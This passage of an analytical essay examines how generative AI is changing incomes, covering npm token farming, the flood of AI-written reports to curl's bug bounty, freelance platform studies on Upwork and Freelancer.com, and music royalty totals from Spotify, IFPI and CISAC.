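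The tea.xyz project, which rewards open-source developers with a cryptocurrency called TEA, has already run into this problem. A package with a higher "impact score" earns more TEA, according to TechRadar's *Amazon researchers uncover major token farming malware scam*. One sign that a package is useful is that other packages depend on it, which is normally hard to achieve. Koren and colleagues report that GitHub, the main site for sharing code, held 13.4 million JavaScript projects in one dataset, while only about 393,000 projects ever served as a component of another.

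Someone who publishes two packages can easily make one depend on the other. AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* describes how people filled npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages, with nearly empty or copied packages. These depended on each other in circles, and each contained a file linking it to a cryptocurrency wallet. The software then created and published more packages automatically. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Detects 150,000 NPM Packages in Worm-Powered Campaign* reports that researchers at the company Sonatype found 15,000 such packages in April 2024, and that a later count reached about 80,000 from 18 accounts. By 12 November 2025, AWS had found more than 150,000.

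AWS calls the packages malicious, although they contained no openly harmful code. The main harm was clutter and wasted storage, and AWS doesn't say how much the farmers earned. The scheme didn't need generative AI, since a simple script can copy a template and generate a name. As with artificial streams in music, the weakness was that the formula paid for a number anybody could inflate. Paying for agents' recorded use would be safer than paying for links between packages, because each fake use would require time on a paid account. Such accounts could still be profitable under pro-rata payment, though.

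### The curl bug bounty

Besides maintainers' income, the ratio π / τ depends on how much work it takes to maintain a package, which AI has also changed. The best record of this change comes from curl, a free data-transfer program with perhaps 30 billion installations.

From April 2019 to January 2026, curl ran a bug bounty, which paid people who reported real security flaws. A bounty isn't a pool, so a flood of bad reports doesn't reduce the payment for a good one. Let p be the chance that a report is valid, b the bounty and c the cost of writing the report. Sending one is worthwhile if

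p × b > c

The average bounty in the first five and a half years of curl's programme was $1,220. If an AI model can produce a plausible report for $1, sending reports is profitable even when only 1 in 1,000 is valid. Each invalid report costs the sender only $1, but someone at curl has to read it.

The table uses figures from posts by Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer: *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), *The pressure*, and his weekly report for 24 October 2026.

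| Period | New reports | Share confirmed as security flaws |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | about 7 a month | 15.4% |
| First half of 2025 | about 2 a week | about 5% |
| September 2025 | 3–4 a week | under 5% for 2025 |
| April 2026 | about double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| May 2026 | more than 1 a day | |
| One week in October 2026 | about 10 a day | |

In 2025, a report typically occupied three or four members of curl's seven-person security team for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. When 1 report in 20 is valid, the team spends 30 to 240 hours for each real flaw, compared with about 10 to 78 hours at the earlier rate. These are rough upper estimates, because the team can dismiss a crude fake in minutes. A long, confidently written report that is wrong takes much longer to disprove. Stenberg works on curl full-time, but he said some of his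 colleagues might have only three hours a week for it.

Obvious AI fakes made up only about 20% of submissions in mid-2025, too few to explain the fall in quality. If the other 80% had been as good as before, about 12% of all reports would still have been valid. Stenberg suspected that AI had misled many of the other reporters too, and that they hid its use better. The reward can't be the whole explanation either, because HackerOne, which hosted the programme, found that reports to other open-source projects paying bounties, such as Ruby and Node, had stayed flat or fallen slightly.

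In January 2026, the open source project curl received seven bug reports in 16 hours (ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*). It stopped paying for reports at the end of that month, after spending more than $100,000 on 87 confirmed flaws, and began taking them through GitHub instead of HackerOne. Submissions dropped sharply. In March, curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards, and the volume soon passed its old level, but most of the reports were now good.

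Ending the bounty may have deterred some people who were submitting guesses in the hope of being paid, but better AI models are the more likely reason for the improvement. In April, maintainers of Firefox, the Linux kernel, Python and more than 20 other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were seeing the same trend.

### Too many correct reports

Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that by October 2026 made-up reports had practically disappeared, and that all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI. In June, curl disclosed 18 security flaws with a single release, a record for the project (Stenberg's release notes). At the old average bounty, curl would have paid about $22,000 for those 18, more than a quarter of what the programme paid out in its first five and a half years.

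Bug reports can continue after an AI tool finds nothing more. In late August 2026, Stenberg wrote that neither Anthropic's Mythos model nor OpenAI's Codex Security could find anything more in curl. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) says that the security company AISLE then sent in 29 reports, and that six flaws it found became official vulnerabilities. The account comes from AISLE, which sells the tool it used.

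In November, a free scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The curl team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). So 91% of the reports identified a real problem, compared with 35% of those from 2019 to 2024. Two weeks later, the team had not dealt with 11 of the bugs.

Better reports take longer to review. In the October 2026 talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg estimated that each issue takes hours to days of work, and said that the fix itself is usually quick. Much of this effort goes into minor problems. As of May 2026, curl had not published a high-severity flaw since October 2023. AI tools also try combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use, so many of the bugs they find have never affected a user.

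Code contributions used to be easier to handle, because about 200 automated checks could screen them before a person looked. But passing the checks doesn't prove that a change is worth having, or that the contributor understands it. In October 2026, after a steep rise in partly AI-written contributions, curl limited each person to two open proposals at a time. Since 26 October it has also handled all but the most serious security reports in public. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that public handling doesn't reduce the work per report but may spread it over more people. Public handling also gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users get the fix.

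Bug bounties pay outsiders to find flaws, but AI has made that easy, and projects now need help checking and repairing what it finds. Companies that depend on curl could pay for this work through support contracts, but an accidental test in July 2026 suggests that few will do so unprompted. The maintainers refused all security reports that month, except from customers with a contract. No new customers signed up, according to Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026). He concluded that commercial users weren't worried. Those users may also have expected the maintainers to return in August, as they did.

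## Contract work on freelance platforms

Freelancers on sites such as Upwork and Fiverr are paid for each job, so their incomes depend on how many jobs clients post, what each one pays and how many people compete for them:

average income per freelancer = number of jobs × price per job / number of freelancers

Suppose 1,000 copywriters share 1,000 jobs a month at $100 each, so they earn an average of $100 a month. If clients start writing a fifth of that copy themselves with ChatGPT, 800 jobs remain, and average earnings fall to $80 at the same price per job.

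Freelancers who use AI can finish jobs sooner, and competition then pushes down prices. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of freelancers in Bangladesh, cites an experiment in which ChatGPT cut the time professionals spent on writing tasks by 40%. At that rate, a copywriter who used to need five hours for a $100 job would need three, and could bid $60 without earning less per hour. Once everyone bids $60, each copywriter would need two-thirds more jobs to earn the same monthly income. Lower prices may attract more clients, as they did for commissioned illustrations in China, but the number of jobs could easily grow by less than two-thirds.

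Freelancers also use AI to write applications, which makes good workers harder to identify because a careless applicant can now send as polished a letter as a careful one. Clients who can't tell applicants apart are more likely to choose the cheapest, so AI-written applications can lower pay even though they don't directly remove jobs.

### The first year after ChatGPT

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) uses difference-in-differences to compare the work histories of Upwork freelancers in occupations more and less exposed to ChatGPT and the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. The economists' summary for Brookings, *Is generative AI a job killer?*, reports a 2% fall in contracts and a 5% fall in earnings for the most exposed freelancers, which implies that their average contract paid about 3% less.

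In other early results, more of the lost income came from getting fewer jobs. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) cites 2023 findings on writing services, where freelancers who still had work got 4.7% fewer jobs and earned 5.1% less a month, while their pay per job hardly changed.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) found in *Who Is AI Replacing?* that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, clients' posts for writing and coding jobs that AI could largely do had fallen 21% relative to posts for jobs needing more manual work. Posts for image creation fell 17% after image generators appeared. The Decoder reports that the study covered 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023, and that the decline was about 30% for writing and 21% for software and web development. If the number of freelancers had stayed the same, a 21% drop in jobs would have meant 27% more freelancers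 per job.

The 21% fall in job posts and the 2% fall in contracts can both be right. Many posts never lead to a hire, and the contract figure covers freelancers whose occupations were exposed to AI to different degrees. Established freelancers may also keep regular clients who don't need to post a job.

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports that Teutloff and colleagues found large falls in demand for work that AI could replace, such as writing and translation, with the sharpest falls in short jobs. In fields that AI complements, such as machine-learning programming, they found that demand rose for skilled workers and fell for novices.

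Hui and colleagues, by contrast, found the largest losses among experienced freelancers who charged more for better work. The two results concern different kinds of work. In writing, AI lets a cheap freelancer produce text that many clients find good enough, so they have no reason to pay extra. In machine learning, AI can do the simple tasks that clients used to give beginners, but somebody still has to design the system.

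### Whether the losses grew

*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) reports that the losses have grown since. The study followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Each freelancer's job category had an exposure score based on the share of its tasks for which a language model could cut the time by at least half without loss of quality. Translation was the most exposed category.

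After ChatGPT's release, contracts in translation, the category most exposed to AI, fell by about 7.0% relative to a category with no exposure. The gap was 9.6% in the final year of data, April 2025 to March 2026. The average freelancer's category was about a third as exposed as translation, which implies a loss of around 3% of contracts in that year.

The percentages are approximate. More than half of the quarterly contract counts were zero, so the researchers added one to every count before taking logarithms. For a freelancer with two contracts a quarter, a 7% fall in the adjusted count means about 10% fewer contracts. The study also leaves out everyone who had closed their account by March 2026. If freelancers in exposed categories were more likely to close their accounts, the true loss was larger.

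To see which freelancers lost the work, Siddiq and Zhang split the sample in half by how much each person's profile, credentials and reputation had raised demand for their services before ChatGPT. In the final year, the better-regarded half's lead in contracts had narrowed by about 10% more in the most exposed category than in an unexposed one. When they split the sample by hourly rate instead, demand had shifted about 8% towards the cheaper half. This shift was too small to distinguish from chance over the whole period after ChatGPT and became clear only in the final year.

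This is good evidence that clients in exposed fields have become less willing to pay for a strong profile. It doesn't show how far rates fell, because the researchers had posted rates only for March 2026. It also doesn't show whether the same clients changed their minds or different clients were hiring.

Job posts suggest that freelance writing has continued to shrink. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) found that content writing fell from 1.84% of Upwork posts in the first half of 2025 to 1.27% in the first half of 2026, a drop of almost a third. Data entry and transcription lost about a fifth of their share. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have an interest in showing that AI creates work for people, so their findings of decline deserve some weight.

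Four programming categories together gained about half a percentage point of all posts in that year. Mobile development gained 2.27 points, reaching 7.81% of posts, and software testing gained 0.58. Small scripts and utilities lost 0.35, and web development lost 1.98, more than any other category. Better coding agents may have reduced the demand for web development. New app releases were rising steeply in the same months, so people who had started an app with an AI agent may have been hiring programmers to finish or test it.

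A larger share of posts doesn't necessarily mean more posts, because the total number of Upwork posts was falling. Chin and colleagues mention that content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall between early 2023 and early 2025.

The study also compared 63 kinds of work by how common each was in ChatGPT conversations relative to Upwork posts. By late 2025, 43 of them had changed as expected, losing share on Upwork if people often used ChatGPT for them or gaining share if people seldom did. Six kinds gained share despite heavy ChatGPT use. The pattern is consistent with clients using ChatGPT to do the work themselves, but it is a correlation, and changes in fashion or software could have changed some categories' shares.

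### What a tailored application used to show

On Freelancer.com, another large platform, workers apply for a job with a price and a short written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model graded the proposals on nine criteria. Five were about tailoring to the job, such as whether the applicant had evidently read the post and understood the task, and these counted double. A proposal nearly identical to another by the same person scored zero on all five. The total score could range from 0 to 18.

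Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher (about three points) improved an applicant's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26. The jobs paid between $30 and $250, so this was a large advantage for a proposal that took a minute and a half on average.

Clients had reason to value the letters. The same worker wrote a better-tailored proposal when they spent more time on it, and workers who spent more time were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. The economists explain this with Michael Spence's theory of signalling, in which a signal is informative if it is easier for able people to send than for others. A programmer who understands the job can describe a solution quickly, while one who doesn't has to work hard to sound convincing and usually sends a standard letter instead.

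AI removed the difference in how much effort proposals took to write. In April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced a tool that writes a proposal with one click, using the job post and the worker's profile. By the spring of 2024, the average proposal score had risen from 5.2 to 7.5, but clients gave the score less weight. Each additional point had once influenced clients as much as lowering the bid by about $9, but now had the effect of lowering it by only about $3. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took less time scored higher. A high score no longer predicted that the worker would complete the job.

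Cui, Dias and Ye's *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) also uses data from Freelancer.com. As Siddiq and Zhang summarise it, access to an AI letter-writing tool led to more tailored letters but weakened the link between tailoring and getting a reply.

The average number of applications per job also rose, from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 afterwards, but the number that clients seriously considered rose only from about 12 to 17. An application's chance of success fell by 55%.

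The ease of writing applications with AI explains only part of this growth. The average worker sent 23% more applications in the later period, while the number of workers per job rose by 76%. Some newcomers may have joined because AI helped them write applications or code, but others may have lost work elsewhere.

### The estimated effect on hiring and pay

Galdin and Silbert couldn't measure the effect on hiring directly from these changes, because AI was also changing the jobs and the workers' productivity. Instead, they modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT, then simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information and nothing else changed.

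| Outcome | Change when proposals carry no information |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wage | −5% |
| Share of posted jobs filled | −1.5% |
| Workers' total gain from the market | −4% |
| Employers' total gain | up by less than 1% |

Wages fall because clients rely more on price when choosing workers. More able workers tend to have higher costs, perhaps because they have better offers elsewhere, so they are at a disadvantage when applicants compete mainly on price. In the model, clients can't rely on reputation instead, because everything else they see, including past ratings, explains only about 3% of the variation in ability. Clients end up about as well off as before, since they get weaker workers but pay them less. They therefore have little reason to press the platform for a better way to identify good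 applicants.

The simulation probably overstates the loss of information up to mid-2024, because clients were still giving tailored proposals a third of their old weight. It also relies on estimates of ability inferred from bids and effort, not from the quality of the code. Actual winning bids fell by 4.6%, from $113 to $108, which is close to the simulated fall in wages, but so much else changed over those years that the match is weak support for the simulation.

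The two studies differ on reputation. On Freelancer.com, the value of a one-standard-deviation increase in reputation score rose from $28 to $46 among the applications that clients considered, perhaps because clients wanted something to replace cover letters. Siddiq and Zhang found that on Upwork, reputation counted for less in categories exposed to AI.

The difference may come from the methods. Siddiq and Zhang measure how much reputation adds to a worker's predicted contracts, and they acknowledge that this amount tends to fall whenever total demand does. Galdin and Silbert measure how clients choose among the applicants for a job, but they have no unaffected comparison group. If Galdin and Silbert are right, beginners are in a difficult position, because a careful application letter was one of the few ways they could compete with workers who already had many good reviews.

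### Why platform revenue can rise when freelancers earn less

A platform earns a commission on total spending, which can grow while most freelancers lose income. For example, if 100 freelancers each earn $1,000 a month, a platform that charges a 20% commission collects $20,000. If 10 of them later earn $6,000 each from large projects and the other 90 earn $500, total spending rises to $105,000 and the platform collects $21,000, although the typical freelancer earns half as much as before.

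Freelancers' earnings are already very uneven. In Siddiq and Zhang's sample, freelancers averaged 2.17 contracts a quarter, but the median was zero.

Platforms also sell services to freelancers. Freelancer.com, for example, offers an AI proposal writer with memberships that cost at least $10 a month, which members pay whether or not they win a job.

The table shows third-quarter figures for each year. Fiverr's figures come from Stockwatch (2025), which reproduces the company's results, and *Fiverr International Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Edgeman, 2026). Upwork's come from Upwork (2025, 2026), with the 2024 amounts calculated from its reported growth rates.

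| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiverr: revenue | $99.6 million | $107.9 million | $90.9 million |
| Fiverr: revenue from its marketplace | $75.1 million | $73.6 million | |
| Fiverr: active buyers | 3.7 million | 3.3 million | |
| Fiverr: yearly spending per buyer | $295 | $330 | |
| Upwork: revenue | about $194 million | $201.7 million | $186 million |
| Upwork: active clients | | 794,000 | |
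| Upwork: yearly spending per client | about $4,800 | $5,036 | $5,418 |

Fiverr's revenue grew 8.3% in 2025, but revenue from its marketplace, where freelancers find clients, fell 2%. All the growth came from its other services, whose revenue rose about 40%. Total revenue is therefore a misleading measure of how freelancing on Fiverr is doing.

The following year, total revenue fell too. Fiverr cut its forecast in July 2026, and Globes' *Fiverr cuts guidance as AI bites* (2026) attributes the cut to AI. Third-quarter revenue was 16% lower than a year earlier at Fiverr and 8% lower at Upwork. At its 2025 investor day, Upwork had forecast that revenue would grow 6% to 8% in 2026.

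The platforms may be losing clients to AI in a second way. Edgeman reports that Fiverr expects changes in online search to keep its traffic lower into 2027, and Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, also said that people were turning from search engines to AI assistants. Some clients may therefore have stopped hiring because they never reached the site, rather than because AI did the job for them.

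### Whether spending per client shows better work

Both companies say demand is moving to larger and more valuable projects, and cite rising spending per client. In its second-quarter results, Upwork acknowledged that "lower-complexity work continues to shift toward automation".

Average spending per client rises when small clients leave. If one client spends $100 a year and another spends $900, the average is $500. If the first leaves, the average rises to $900, even though freelancers earn no more than before. At Fiverr in 2025, spending per buyer rose by 11.7% and the number of buyers fell by 11.7%, so total yearly spending fell about 1%.

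In the year to September 2025, 794,000 clients spent an average of $5,036 each on Upwork, a total of $4.0 billion, or about $1 billion a quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, they spent $914 million, roughly 9% less. Combined with the rise in spending per client, this fall implies that between 7% and 15% of clients had left. Spending per contract rose 9%, so the number of contracts probably fell by around 16%.

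Upwork reported that spending on freelancers with AI skills rose 55% to $112 million in the quarter, an increase of about $40 million. On the same rough baseline, spending on other freelancers fell by about $126 million, or 14%. Growth in AI work offset about a third of the decline in other work. The true share may be smaller, because some of the growth could come from established freelancers who added AI skills to their profiles.

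AI-related projects also pay more, mainly because they are bigger. Chin and colleagues found that posted budgets for fixed-price AI-related projects were 52% higher than for other projects in the same category and month. Advertised rates for hourly AI-related jobs were only about 1.5% higher, but freelancers worked 41% more hours on them in the first 90 days. A freelancer who wins such a contract gets steadier work and spends less unpaid time applying for jobs.

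### Who made the move

Work requiring AI skills made up 12% of spending on Upwork in the third quarter of 2026. If the average AI-related project pays about 70% more than others, as unadjusted posted budgets suggest, these projects would be about 8% of the total. The share of freelancers who have moved into this work is unknown. It could be lower than 8% if a few specialists win most of the projects, or higher if many people occasionally take one on.

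Freelancers who already had technical skills were best placed to move to other work. Teutloff and colleagues found that demand rose for experienced machine-learning programmers but not for novices. Chin and colleagues cite a study by Yiu and others in which freelancers in fields exposed to AI moved away from their old specialities and bid for higher-value contracts. Some of them were held back by skills tied to one field. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* reports that some freelancers in the same study left the platform.

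A copywriter can't easily move into the growing areas of work by offering to write with AI, because AI-written content's share of AI-related posts fell between 2023 and 2025. The shares for video production, social-media campaigns, marketing automation and connecting AI models to other software rose. These projects also tend to require several skills from one person, such as generating a video, editing it and adding motion graphics. Pairs of tasks that clients rarely requested together before generative AI made up 8.4% of the task pairs in AI-related posts, compared with 2.4% in other posts.

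Demand has therefore shifted to higher-value work in part of the market, but this does not show what happened to the people who used to do the simpler jobs. Upwork could find out by following everyone who earned money from writing, translation or data entry in 2022 and reporting their median income today, counting those who left as zero.

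## What has happened to creators' incomes overall

Many creators earn money from several sources. A copywriter who loses jobs on Upwork may find others elsewhere, and a musician whose streaming royalties fall may play more concerts. To tell whether AI has made creators poorer, researchers would need their total income before and after it arrived. The best-known industry totals instead measure the money that platforms, broadcasters and venues pay to the companies and societies that represent creators.

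### Music revenue is still growing

Spotify paid out more than $11 billion for 2025, over 10% more than the year before, and half of it went to independent artists and labels, according to Hellman. IFPI, which represents record companies, puts worldwide recorded music revenue at $31.7 billion in its *Global Music Report 2026* (2026). That total covers only the money paid through to labels, distributors and artists, according to Music Business Worldwide's *10 quick (and crucial) takeaways from IFPI’s Global Music Report 2026*. RIAA (2026), the American record companies' association, has US figures up to June 2026.

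Songwriters get much of their money through collecting societies, whose international confederation is CISAC. Its member societies also collect for film-makers, playwrights, visual artists and writers. Schlinger (2026), in *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen*, reports that the societies collected about €15.5 billion in total for 2025.

| Total | Period | Amount | Growth on a year earlier |
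|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify's payouts | 2025 | over $11 billion | over 10% |
| Recorded music, worldwide (IFPI) | 2025 | $31.7 billion | 6.4% |
| Recorded music, United States (RIAA) | first half of 2026 | $6 billion | 6.9% |
| Collecting societies, worldwide (CISAC) | 2025 | €15.5 billion | 11.3% |

These amounts overlap, so they can't be added together. IFPI's total includes the recording side of Spotify's payouts, and CISAC's includes some of the songwriting side.

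CISAC's figure of 11.3% growth in collections is misleading because about 52% of the increase came from a new member, the Mechanical Licensing Collective, which collects songwriters' royalties from US streaming services. Those royalties existed before, but CISAC didn't count them. Without the new member, collections grew by about 5.4%, less than the 6.6% that CISAC's *Global Collections Report 2025* (2025) gives for 2024. Digital music income rose by 27.9% with the new member's money and by about 12% without it.

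The amount societies collect can also move differently from the amount they pay creators in the same year. The French authors' society SACD distributed a record amount in 2025 while its collections fell because film and television income declined, according to Satellifacts' *SACD : niveau record des répartitions et baisse des perceptions en 2025* (2026). Societies pay out money some time after they collect it, so payments to authors may fall later.

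Music revenue has kept growing while AI uploads multiplied. This is weak evidence that musicians are unharmed, because dilution redistributes revenue without changing the total. The totals also include royalties that services paid to AI uploaders and to fraudsters such as Michael Smith. IFPI's chief executive, Victoria Oakley, said the growth "means even greater financial returns for artists". That follows only if artists as a group keep their share of the revenue, and IFPI's total doesn't separate artists' share from labels'.

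### How Spotify's payouts are distributed

Spotify publishes more about the distribution of its payouts than other services do. The table combines Music Business Worldwide's counts for 2017 and 2025 with its counts for 2024. The counts are based on recording and songwriting royalties before labels, distributors and publishers take their shares.

| Royalties from Spotify in the year | Artists in 2017 | Artists in 2024 | Artists in 2025 |
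|---|---|---|---|
| Over $1,000 | 91,200 | | 303,200 |
| Over $10,000 | 23,400 | 71,200 | 81,100 |
| Over $100,000 | 4,300 | 12,500 | 13,800 |
| Over $1 million | 460 | | 1,540 |

The number of artists above each threshold more than tripled in eight years. Some of the increase comes from growth in payouts, and some from inflation. If prices rose by 3% a year, an artist would have needed about $12,700 in 2025 to match $10,000 in 2017.

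The money is also very concentrated. Spotify (2026) says its top 80 artists each generated more than $10 million. Together with the roughly 1,460 others who each generated more than $1 million, they must have generated at least $2.26 billion, a fifth of the total, and probably much more.

However, artists far below the top have also gained. The 10,000th-ranked artist's royalties rose from $34,000 in 2014 to $131,000 in 2024, while the 100,000th-ranked artist's rose from under $600 to almost $6,000, according to Music Week's *Spotify Loud & Clear 2025 report breaks down its $10 billion role*. The gap between them narrowed over that decade, from a ratio of at least 57 to 1 to about 22 to 1. In 2025, the 100,000th-ranked artist generated more than $7,300, an increase of over 20% from 2024 and about twice the growth in total payouts. During the same year, AI tracks went from a small share of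 new releases to around 40%.

This is fairly good evidence that AI music did not take much income from moderately successful artists on Spotify in 2025. It isn't proof, because the artist at a given rank may be a different person each year. If an artist earned $6,000 in 2024 and $2,000 in 2025, that loss does not appear in the comparison, and the artist who takes their place counts as a gain.

Spotify also says little about most uploaders. It had 12 million uploaders in 2024. If that number was about the same in 2025, around 97% generated no more than $1,000 that year, and the typical uploader probably earned close to nothing. Many are hobbyists who never expected to make a living from music, so their low earnings are not in themselves a sign of harm. But others are beginners who hoped to build a career, and the data don't distinguish the two groups.

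Spotify reports that more than 90% of self-releasing artists' royalties in 2025 went to those who had been releasing music for over a year. Newer self-releasing acts, both AI and human, therefore received less than 10% between them.

### How a total can rise while the typical creator earns less

Suppose 1,000 musicians generate $1 million a year. Ten stars get 60% of it, and the other 990 split the rest equally. Labels and distributors keep 20% of each musician's share. The median musician, who is one of the 990, then takes home $323. The next year, total revenue grows by 10%, but four other things also change.

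| Change, each added to those above it | Median take-home income |
|---|---|
| Starting point | $323 |
| Total revenue grows by 10% | $356 |
| The stars' share rises from 60% to 62% | $338 |
| The number of other musicians rises by 10% | $307 |
| Intermediaries' share rises from 20% to 22% | $299 |
| Prices rise by 3% | $291 |

Revenue is at a record high, but the median musician's income has fallen 10% after inflation. None of the four changes is large, and only the growth in the number of musicians has an obvious link to AI.

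The median can also fall without any existing musician losing income. If 1,100 newcomers each upload a song that nobody plays, most musicians now earn nothing and the median falls to zero. AI generators bring in this kind of newcomer. A useful measure of harm would therefore track the people who were already earning money, including those who later quit.

### Wages and employment of American artists

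Unlike platform data, government statistics cover income from every employer or client. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) used two American sources from 2017 to 2024: a survey of employers about jobs and wages, and a household survey that also reaches the self-employed. It gave each artistic occupation an exposure score based on how many of its tasks a language model could do or substantially help with. It then compared occupations with high and low scores before and after the release of ChatGPT.

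Through 2023, occupations more exposed to AI had no clear loss of earnings. The estimates were close to zero, and some were slightly positive. Some versions of the analysis found weaker job growth in these occupations in 2023, but others didn't. The clearest change was an increase in working hours, possibly because artists spent more time trying out variations with AI. If hours rise and yearly earnings stay the same, pay per hour falls.

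Makridis writes in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing* that the findings show little evidence so far of a broad fall in artists' earnings. That is fair for the first year after ChatGPT, but there are several reasons not to assume it still holds in 2026.

The most important limitation of the earnings results is that they mostly describe the period before AI content became common. On Spotify, AI tracks were still under 1% of weekly releases in January 2024, and AI text was much rarer in new e-books in 2023 than it was two years later. The official statistics also lag. The American employer survey combines several years of responses in each estimate, and the household survey asks about income over the previous twelve months, so an answer given in early 2023 mainly covers 2022.

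The exposure score is a poor measure for some of the people most affected, because it measures what language models can do, while musicians and illustrators compete mainly with sound and image generators. A composer could have a low score and still lose work to a music generator such as Suno. And because the study compares artists with other artists, it would not detect any loss that affected high- and low-scoring occupations equally.

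Average earnings can also rise because low earners quit, even if nobody who stays earns more, just as Upwork's spending per client rises when small clients leave. The uncertain result for employment therefore matters as much as the reassuring one for earnings. If the statistics classify people by their main occupation, they also leave out those who earn a little from a song or a novel while working another job.

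Makridis also used a Gallup panel that asked the same workers about AI from 2023 to 2025. Artists used AI mostly for ideas and other support, not for finished work. He concludes that AI had begun to rearrange artists' tasks but had not yet done artists much harm, and he leaves open whether losses come later. An article from his university, W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026), recounts his comparison of AI to MP3 files and downloads, which hit CD sales hard before artists adapted through concerts and streaming. Even if an industry recovers after years of losses, the same musicians may not be there to benefit.

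### What surveys of creators can and can't measure

Surveys are quicker than official statistics, and researchers can use them to ask people directly whether they have lost income to AI. Survey results are also easy to misread, mainly because people choose whether to answer.

Surveys can overstate how many creators have lost income to AI, because those who have lost money have more reason to respond. Suppose a society has 10,000 members and AI has cost 1,000 of them (10%) some income. If 30% of those members reply but only 5% of the others do, the society gets 300 replies from people who lost income and 450 from people who didn't. It would report that 40% of respondents had lost income, four times the share among all members.

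Collecting more replies doesn't correct for bias in who chooses to take part. *IFRRO Releases New Study on AI, Copyright Issues* (Albanese, 2026) describes a study by the international federation of reproduction rights organisations, which license the copying of text and images. The study included a worldwide survey of nearly 2,000 people. In a random sample of that size, chance alone would rarely move a percentage by more than about two points, but that margin doesn't account for who chose to respond. A survey of 200 creators picked at random, most of whom replied, would be better evidence than one of 20,000 volunteers.

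Respondents may also be wrong about the cause. An author who earned less per page from Kindle Unlimited in 2023 than in 2022 might have blamed AI, although most of the growth in new books came later. Artists' pay was also low long before generative AI. Laliotis and Makridis, in *Les Misérables?*, compared European artists with other employees from 2009 to 2023, allowing for differences such as age. Artists ranked about 0.46 wage deciles lower, or between four and five places in a wage ranking of 100 workers. They ranked 0.28 deciles below other professionals.

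Mistakes that understate losses are just as likely. A musician who loses $2 out of $700 to dilution has no way to notice. A photographer doesn't learn when a customer picks an AI image ranked two places higher. Creators who have left the profession often drop off the mailing list, so the worst losses may be missing.

Creators who deal directly with clients give the most believable accounts of how AI has affected their income. A translator knows if a publisher that used to order full translations now sends machine output to correct at a lower rate, and an illustrator can name the client who stopped commissioning covers. Surveys should therefore be more informative about contract work than about royalties, especially if they ask about lost commissions and fees instead of general impressions.

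### The forecast that a quarter of music income was at risk

A widely repeated claim about future losses comes from *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024), which CISAC commissioned from the consultancy PMP Strategy. CISAC announced in *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024) that 24% of music creators' revenue and 21% of audiovisual creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028.

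PMP Strategy interviewed about 50 people from the two industries and held workshops with collecting societies. It used past growth to project how much societies would collect for music creators in 2028 without generative AI. It then estimated that AI music would replace 30% of digital income, 22% of income from television and radio, 22% of income from concerts and background music, and 21% of income from CDs and video.

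The headline is roughly an average of these rates. For example, if digital income were 40% of the total and the other three kinds 55%, then

share at risk = 0.40 × 30% + 0.55 × 22% = 24%

The 24% figure is therefore only as reliable as the replacement rates, which came from the interviews and workshops rather than from observed losses. Many participants knew the business well, but collecting societies also had an interest in a high figure because they were asking governments for stronger protection.

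The income "at risk" is measured against what creators would have collected without AI, not against what they collect now. If the forecast loss of €4 billion in 2028 is 24%, creators would have collected about €16.7 billion that year without AI and about €12.7 billion with it. They collected €12.59 billion in 2024, according to Music Week's *CISAC: Music creator royalties up 7.2% in 2024*, so PMP Strategy was predicting several years of almost no growth. After inflation, that would still be a serious loss.

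Record collections in 2025 don't refute the forecast, because nobody can observe what societies would have collected without AI. Growth of 5.4% instead of 6.6% could reflect AI, exchange rates or the weak television market.

The streaming forecast is easier to check because it includes a figure for 2025. PMP Strategy expected fully AI-generated music to take about 5% of consumer streaming revenue that year and 18% in 2028, not counting new AI-based services. Researchers estimated the actual share of Spotify's payouts at about 0.3% in early 2026. AI tracks got at most 3% of plays on Deezer in June 2026, and Deezer had refused to pay for most such plays the year before. The prediction for 2025 was too high by a factor of ten or more.

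Spotify's AI share would have to grow 60-fold to reach 18%. On Deezer, AI's share of plays grew between two- and sixfold in the nine months to June 2026. If Spotify's share kept growing at the slower of those rates, it would reach 18% in late 2030, and at the faster rate, by early 2028. But much of the increase on Deezer may have been fraud, and neither rate is likely to last if services keep AI music out of recommendations or stop paying for it.

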